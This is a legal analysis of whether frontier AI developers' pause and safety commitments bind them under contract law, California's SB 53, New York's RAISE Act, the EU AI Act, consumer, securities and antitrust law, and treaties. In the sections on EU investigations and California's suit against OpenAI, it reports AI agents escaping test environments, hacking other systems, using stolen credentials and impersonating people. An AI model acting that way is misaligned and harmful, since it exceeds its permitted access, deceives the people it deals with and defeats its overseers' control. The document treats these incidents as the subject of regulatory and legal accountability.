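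*Krell* partly supports the developer. Vaughan Williams thought the procession was the basis of the contract for the owner as much as for the hirer. He said that if the king had died before the coronation, Henry could not have insisted on having the rooms. So a supplier can also benefit from the rule if the deal had the same foundation for both sides. The Restatement doesn't limit the rule to the paying party. The manufacturer in *Karl Wendt* tried to use it against one of its dealers, but the trial judge refused to let the jury consider that defence.

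The public body could answer, like the passenger on Derby Day, that it paid the developer to pause, that it still wants the pause, and that its reasons do not concern the developer. The developer would find it awkward to argue that the pause has no value to a customer that is asking for it.

### The developer's own part in the race

The party seeking to be excused must also be free of fault, and a frontier developer helps to create the race it complains about. The best-known case on this point is *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (Wright, 1935), decided by the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Canada. Maritime had hired a trawler, the St. Cuthbert, that it could not lawfully use without a licence. It operated five such boats, but the government would license only three. Maritime chose three others, then tried to return the St. Cuthbert and stop paying for it.

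Wright called this "a self-induced frustration" and held Maritime to the contract. The company could have had a licence for the St. Cuthbert if it had asked, and its reasons for preferring the other boats did not matter. He also warned that *Krell* was "certainly not one to be extended", especially when both parties had known of the risk and had not provided for it.

The comparison is only partly fair to a developer. Maritime decided which boats got licences, but Anthropic can't decide whether Google trains a larger model. Still, a developer releases models that its rivals try to match, and it can press governments to slow everyone down. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that its efforts seem weaker than its own reasoning requires, though they grant that the politics are difficult. A judge would want to know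 whether the rival would have got as far without the developer's help.

The argument is also somewhat circular. Suppose five developers each promise to pause, and each then claims that the other four have made its pause pointless. If a court accepts all five claims, no developer pauses, even though all five could have kept their promises and achieved what they wanted.

The objection describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to. Karnofsky does not think this is the real situation. He believes that some companies would race ahead whatever Anthropic did, though he chose not to name them and accepts that this could change. If he is right about even one capable company, the objection is much weaker. But a developer that made this argument in court would have to name the company and prove that it would have raced ahead anyway.

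### Has the pause become pointless yet?

Frustration requires an event that has already happened. Henry could not have refused to pay on 20 June on the ground that the king might fall ill. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it could not yet have used this excuse.

Developers can fairly reply that they need to plan. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke its competitor clause, and said this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff needed to know which safeguards to work on, and would choose different ones if they were aiming for what was achievable rather than for very low risk. The need to plan is a good reason for a company to amend a policy it is free to change, but it doesn't excuse a company from a contract before anything has gone wrong.

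The most appealing reply is that a promise with no remaining purpose serves nobody. If a pause really would make a catastrophe more likely, insisting on it just because someone had once paid for it would be perverse. But the public body would presumably not want such a pause either, and it can release the developer or agree to a different safeguard, as Murphy's landlords agreed to other uses of their site. If it hears the developer's evidence and still refuses, it may be mistaken, but a judge would have reason to suspect that the pause still served some purpose.

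## Does any other law hold a developer to its word?

Several laws do, but none requires a developer to pause just because it once said it would. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union requires them to control severe risks whatever they have promised. Other laws punish companies that mislead customers or investors. Under these laws, a judge or regulator mostly considers whether the developer followed its framework and told the truth. The difficulty of keeping a promise matters much less than in a contract case, where a developer could at least argue that its promise had become unreasonably hard to keep. Competition is more useful to a developer as a reason for changing the promise in advance, which these laws often allow.

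### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a covered company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

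A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and "comply with" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to release a model. It covers catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

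Suppose a large developer's framework says that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. If the company skips a test, California can seek a penalty without proving that anyone relied on the promise or gave something in exchange for it. The legislature let companies decide most of what their frameworks say, though. A developer has to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, but it doesn't have to promise to stop if the safeguards fail.

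The statute has no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. So a developer can't argue that its model's advice on making a pathogen doesn't count because a competitor's model gives the same advice. Anthropic rejected the same argument in its 2023 policy.

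A developer can change its framework, however. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors have stopped running this test" would probably be enough if it were true. It also doesn't require advance notice, although Anthropic's 2023 policy did.

The law is less clear on whether a developer can drop a test immediately and publish the change three weeks later. The 30-day rule seems to allow that delay. But the developer must comply with its published framework, and the attorney general could argue that the old version applies until the new one is published. The framework must also describe how the developer will revisit and update it. If that description included a 60-day notice period for changes, the developer would have to follow it, at least until it had properly changed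 the notice period too.

SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. So a developer that sincerely planned in March to pause has not broken either rule by changing its mind in June, but it might have if it was still advertising the pause in July.

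The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. In the earlier example, a four-month pause cost a developer $500 million in profit, so a single penalty would hardly affect its decision.

California also has to find out about a violation. A large developer releasing a new model must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that comparable disclosures under the EU's AI Act go directly to regulators. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company must not punish them for it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the statute when it released a new coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI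 disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company denied it.

### New York and the European Union

New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have considered whether a release was too dangerous even if the company's own framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's.

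The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework, comply with it and explain material changes. They will also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that a company can't remove by editing its own policy. It applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that provides such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

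A company can show that it meets these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Under the chapter, each signatory writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go on developing, selling or using a model only if the model's risks meet those criteria. If they don't, the company must first reduce them, which may mean withholding the model or withdrawing it from sale.

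A regulator oversees this pause commitment. The signatories choose their criteria and can revise them, but they must explain each revision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act has no exemption for a company under competitive pressure. A developer could try to revise its criteria to count only the risk its model adds to the risk from rivals' models. The Commission could reply that the Act requires the company to reduce the risks from its own model, and leaving the code would not remove that duty.

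| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Changing the framework | Allowed, with a published justification | Allowed, with a published justification | Allowed, but the Act's own duties remain |
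| Exception for competition | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The European penalty is large enough to affect a decision about a pause. If the developer in the earlier example had worldwide sales of $30 billion a year, a fine of 3 per cent would be $900 million, equal to the sales it expected to lose by waiting. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since 2 August 2026, and can also restrict a model's sale.

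The Commission may soon test those powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission would first have to deal with lawyers' objection, which The Next Web reported in October, that the Act exempts research and testing. If they are right, the Act may not cover a company's experiments on models it has not yet released.

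### Why developers keep two sets of promises

OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, and the document is also the public summary of the company's framework under the European code. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The company also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go further than the law requires.

Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance framework. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control over AI. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic calls the RSP "our voluntary framework" and says it addresses laws such as SB 53 "in separate compliance frameworks".

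The companies have sensible reasons for this. SB 53 defines the harms it covers by deaths and dollar losses, while Anthropic's policy concerns the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic also wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures instead of listing every legal duty. Unlike the legal thresholds, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model.

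But a developer can face a penalty for breaking a promise in its compliance document, so it has a reason to include only promises it is sure to keep and to put its ambitions elsewhere. Anthropic puts its security and alignment goals in a separate roadmap, and the RSP describes them as "not hard commitments". Its promises to delay a model, which depend on what competitors are doing, are in the RSP itself. California probably can't penalise a company merely for breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

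OpenAI's legal document requires the company to withhold a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. The document also provides for tests before release. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it has no competitor clause. So if a reckless rival led OpenAI to loosen its voluntary safeguards, the company would still have to follow its legal document or amend it.

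Amending the framework might not be difficult. OpenAI decides what counts as an acceptable risk and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold. It reviews the framework at least once a year and may take new industry practices into account, which could include weaker ones if its rivals lowered their standards. A committee of the non-profit's board oversees material changes, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30 days, as SB 53 requires.

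The attorney general might reject this division between legal and voluntary promises. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the companies' voluntary policies arguably fit that description. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices. The companies could reply that they only have to comply with the framework they publish under the law, and that they have clearly labelled which document that is. Their reading seems more natural. Still, the rule against misleading statements covers anything a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk, so Anthropic may not falsely claim to have met a goal in its roadmap, even though it is allowed to miss one.

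### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights shared by a community.

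Broken safety promises are central to the claim of deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta still has to prove these allegations.

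Other parts of the case don't depend on a promise. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists a claim that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the danger. Bonta also treats the agents' tricks, such as using stolen credentials and impersonating people, as deceptive acts by OpenAI.

The claims Vinyas lists do not include a violation of SB 53. That statute may have been of little use to Bonta, because the break-in fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and SB 53 provides only for limited penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can ask for court orders, the return of money and profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in such penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical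 mesh, counting a very large number of separate violations. Following a framework would not protect OpenAI from an unfair competition claim, because SB 53 leaves a company's other legal duties in place.

In the complaint, Bonta makes competition part of the accusation, alleging that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If OpenAI argued that it had to rush its tests to keep up with Anthropic, it would confirm his account of its motives.

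Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the break-in. The comparison with other laboratories might help OpenAI argue that its conduct was not unfair by industry standards. It wouldn't help if OpenAI's statements about its monitoring were false, because customers who believed them were misinformed regardless of what Google or Anthropic was doing.

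Florida's Attorney General also sued OpenAI in June under the state's law on deceptive practices. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Vinyas notes that the states' requests range from disclosure of incidents to a halt in evaluating or developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. If a judge ordered such a halt, OpenAI would have to pause without having promised to. It could ask the judge to change the order because a rival was pulling ahead, but it couldn't change the order on its own.

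Four advocacy groups brought a different kind of case on 12 November. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes Musk's former xAI. They say the companies "have been frank" about the danger but have no realistic plan to prevent it. That makes it harder to accuse the companies of hiding the danger, but the Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful or unfair practices. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property. The groups may be able to do so, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation could count staff time diverted to countering a threat to its mission.

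### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act similarly forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the commission's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The commission can bring a case under section 5, but customers can't.

The Federal Trade Commission has often used the law against companies that broke their privacy policies. These policies resemble safety commitments because a company writes them alone, publishes them and usually keeps the right to change them. In 2004 the commission settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, then rented it to marketers. It later rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new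 terms to information it had already collected. The commission treated the retroactive change as unfair, and Gateway agreed not to do so again without customers' consent.

So a company may be able to change its promise for future customers but not for people who have already acted on it. A bank that had paid for a year's access to a model because the developer publicly promised regular safety tests might have a complaint of this kind, but someone who had only read the policy would not. The commission would also have to decide the case was worth bringing.

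A settlement with the government can make a promise much harder to abandon. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. If a developer accepted a similar order about its safety tests, it would need the government's agreement or a successful legal challenge to get out of the order, even if its competitors had stopped testing.

### What can shareholders enforce?

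Investors can sue if a company misled them about something important and they lost money as a result. But judges often treat statements of aspiration as too vague to mislead anyone. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned for breaking the company's code of ethics, which it had publicly praised. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that a code of conduct expresses what a company hopes its people will do and doesn't guarantee that they all will.

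A developer that says it aims to build AI safely would have much the same defence. Anthropic's descriptions of the RSP as a "living document" and of its roadmap goals as less than hard commitments would also help its defence. A statement that a particular laboratory tested a particular model is easier to prove false than a statement of aims.

A company can still face a lawsuit over general assurances if it uses them to hide known problems. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Investors sued, saying Massey had misled them by repeatedly praising its safety record and understating its injury rates. In 2012 a federal judge let the case continue, rejecting the company's argument that its statements were too vague to matter.

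According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic warned in its amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, which contains the prospectus for its share sale, that a catastrophe involving AI could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Investors who read that warning would have trouble claiming that the company had described AI as safe. Anthropic also states in the RSP that it will "continually update" the policy, so they could hardly say they expected all its safeguards to last.

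A warning doesn't protect a company that hides something that has already gone wrong. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning that privacy failures might happen when it allegedly already knew about a serious one. Similarly, a developer that warned it might lose control of its agents could mislead investors if it had already lost control of them many times and kept quiet.

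Securities law does little to help investors hold a company to a promised pause. They normally need to show a financial loss, and the share price may well rise when the company drops a costly safety commitment.

Shareholders may have another claim because Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must weigh profit, the company's public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not people injured by an untested model. Those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

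The directors would also find it fairly easy to defend their decision. They satisfy the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. They may consider competition, so Anthropic's board could reasonably conclude that falling behind would harm the company's shareholders and its mission. OpenAI's directors have less freedom on safety questions because of the conditions the company accepted from the attorneys general.

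## What changes if developers or governments make the promise to each other?

In a mutual pause, each developer promises to pause in exchange for its rivals' promises to do the same. This exchange supplies the consideration that a published policy lacks. If one developer breaks the agreement, the others can stop performing too, without having to show impracticability. They can't do this if the faster competitor never signed the agreement.

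### When a rival breaks its promise

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign a contract that forbids each of them to train a model above a set scale for twelve months. They let inspectors into their data centres. In the fourth month, Cedar starts a training run above that scale. Assume for now that the contract is lawful.

Under section 237 of the Restatement, a party need not keep performing if the other side has committed a material breach and failed to fix it. A judge deciding whether a breach is material considers how much of the expected benefit the other parties have lost, whether money could make up for the loss, how likely the offender is to correct the breach, and whether it acted in good faith. All four factors count against Cedar. Its restraint was most of what it had to offer, and damages would not restore the others' position in the race.

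Alder and Birch can therefore suspend their own pauses. If Cedar doesn't stop within a reasonable time, they can end the agreement and claim damages. They don't have to prove that pausing had become extremely hard, and they can do this even though they predicted the breach. By contrast, a developer that pleads impracticability after predicting a race would probably lose.

A minor breach by one developer would not free the others. If Cedar sent the inspectors a report three days late, Alder could complain but would have to keep pausing. Suspicion wouldn't be enough either. If Alder resumed training because of a false rumour about Cedar, Alder would be the one in breach, and both of the others could then resume. It would be safer to use section 251 of the Restatement, which lets a developer with reasonable grounds to expect a serious breach demand an assurance, suspend its own performance if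 that is reasonable, and treat a failure to reply adequately within a reasonable time as a refusal to perform.

Alder has also made a promise to Birch, which has done nothing wrong. If the contract makes each pause conditional on both of the other pauses, Cedar's breach releases Alder completely. If the contract is instead a set of two-way deals, Alder may still owe Birch its pause. Which of these applies would probably depend on the contract's wording.

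### When the rival never signed

Now suppose only Alder and Birch signed, and Cedar is based in another country. In the fourth month, Cedar releases a much stronger model. Alder wants to resume training, but Birch is still keeping its promise, so Alder has no breach to rely on.

Alder's best argument is frustration of purpose. The argument is stronger for Alder than for a developer paid by a public body to pause, because Alder and Birch each wanted the other's restraint rather than money. But Birch's pause is still worth something to Alder, because it keeps one competitor from pulling ahead and means one fewer company is training more dangerous models.

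Alder must also show that Cedar's restraint was a basic assumption of the contract. Alder would have a strong case if the contract stated that both developers were signing because no outsider could train such a model within the year. If the contract didn't mention outsiders, a judge would ask what the two companies knew, and American developers know a great deal about foreign competition. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. If two developers read this and then signed a pause that didn't provide for a Chinese competitor, they would probably bear the risk themselves.

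If Birch were equally worried about Cedar, Alder and Birch could agree to cancel the contract. Alder would need a court only if Birch wanted the pause to continue.

### What the companies have actually agreed

No group of frontier developers has announced a contract like this, though many of their leaders say they want some kind of joint restraint. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that if other developers near the frontier verifiably slowed down or paused, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" too. That is a prediction about its own behaviour, and it depends on other developers doing so first or at the same time.

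On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down now. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause but were concerned about where the technology was heading.

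According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the statement's signatories acknowledge that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. If either company later promised to pause and then used competition as an excuse, the other side could cite the statement as further evidence that the company had foreseen the problem.

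In his September essay, Amodei went further and proposed that companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The other leaders responded within hours. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through".

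None of the companies promised to limit how fast it develops AI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting them. Both companies have therefore publicly promised to accept outside scrutiny, and Anthropic has begun to carry out its promise. The later White House accord covers controls and audits but not the speed of development.

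The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would include audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successors without human help), and a broader system for pacing frontier AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying them should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points but thought Anthropic's idea of good safety practice was still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic can follow some of these rules voluntarily, but it can't impose them on competitors such as Google.

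David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, doubted that the companies meant it. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors. He also highlighted the argument that a slowdown would let China catch up. The two objections are hard to reconcile, since a company that accepted his dare would give up the lead he wants to keep. But he is right that a developer can admit inspectors or lengthen its tests without anyone's permission. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

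In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic's treatment of its 2023 pause commitment gives him some support. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He writes that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to, whereas an evaluator at Anthropic might earn a fifth as much as the staff nearby and eventually apply for a job there. He compares this to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud Andersen failed to stop.

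An enforceable contract between developers would partly address Karpf's objection, because Anthropic could not change it on its own. But it would still be an agreement among the companies he does not trust, and it might be illegal.

### Why the agreement might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or to limit output, since limiting output also raises prices.

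Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit production, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities triggers a pause. Its developer stops work on it, other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models, and they all resume once they have met defined safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

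- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies promise each other to pause, a court might condemn the agreement automatically.

Felstead points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work also prove that the companies have made an agreement. Alder, Birch and Cedar would have created written evidence against themselves.

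Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a judge might be more generous to AI developers because the danger is catastrophic and falls mainly on people who aren't their customers. That seems reasonable, especially if a pause were short and an outsider decided when it began. But a developer's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the customers' losses.

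On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the company leaders' responses to Amodei's essay formed an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

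The case looks weak on those facts. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. It is hard to find one in messages that set no limit, date or penalty, since people can agree with an essay without agreeing to do anything. A signed agreement to pause would give the subscribers a much better case.

### What happens to an illegal promise

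Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract if doing so would carry out an antitrust violation. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to finish paying for onions because, he said, the sale was part of an illegal plan to keep onions off the market. The Supreme Court made him pay, because paying for goods one has bought is not itself a restraint of trade. But it distinguished his case from those in which a judgment would itself enforce conduct that the Sherman Act forbids.

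If the pause were illegal, an order to keep pausing would be an order of that kind. So if Alder, Birch and Cedar had made an unlawful agreement and Cedar broke it, Alder could not get an injunction against Cedar, and probably couldn't get damages. Cedar could not hold Alder to its promise either. A developer that wanted to leave would not need to prove impracticability or anyone's breach, because it would have no enforceable duty.

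### What a government could approve

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified thresholds, since obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. Congress could instead exempt certain safety agreements. One proposal, published in Lawfare, is to copy the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. If an exemption covered pauses, Alder could enforce the contract, subject to the ordinary rules on breach and excuse.

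Regulators can offer less protection. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives advisory opinions. Neither stops customers or state attorneys general from suing. Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of their plan and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised those officials to grant it. Informal White House approval of a pause wouldn't protect AI developers either.

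Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Both positions are defensible, because companies need little legal protection to improve their own tests but much more to agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

American officials have been wary. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but had to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). His department and the FTC had opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone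 should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion. By October the administration's position had hardened, and it accused the companies of trying to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

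US senators tried earlier in 2026 to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

The European Commission has sent mixed signals. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier AI models in September (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). But the EU's antitrust chief argued the same month that competition reduces the risk from AI (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). A senior American official, speaking at the same event as the antitrust chief, said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

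Many outside experts also oppose a special exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists by the business lobby, found that most would reject an exemption but would welcome guidance. One specialist warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". But Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. He may well be right about shared research and testing, but a promise by competitors to stop building better products is the hardest kind of cooperation to defend.

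### When governments promise each other

Governments could avoid the antitrust problem by making a treaty and passing laws that require their companies to pause. A treaty could also bind Cedar's country, which a contract between Alder and Birch could not. Amodei wrote in September that the easiest agreement with authoritarian states would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A promise to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. By November he could cite White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

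Treaty law has its own version of the excuse. Under article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform.

Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use a change of circumstances as an excuse if it caused the change by breaking its international obligations to the treaty's other parties. Article 62 is also stricter than the Restatement about changes the parties foresaw. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

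The International Court of Justice held in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997) that the rule applies "only in exceptional cases". Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty. It argued that communism had fallen, the project had become less profitable, and scientists knew more about the environmental damage. The court accepted that much had changed but found that the changes had not radically transformed Hungary's remaining duties.

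A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty because its companies were losing money would face much the same difficulty as Hungary did. It might have a stronger case if an outsider's new model threatened its national security, but it would still have to show that the parties had not foreseen this, which would be hard for an American government after years of public argument about racing with China.

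Hungary also argued that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty first, by building a canal to divert the river. The court replied that Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the water in October 1992, five months after Hungary's announcement, so Hungary had acted too early. A state that resumed training because a rival was building a huge data centre could make the same mistake if their treaty banned only the training.

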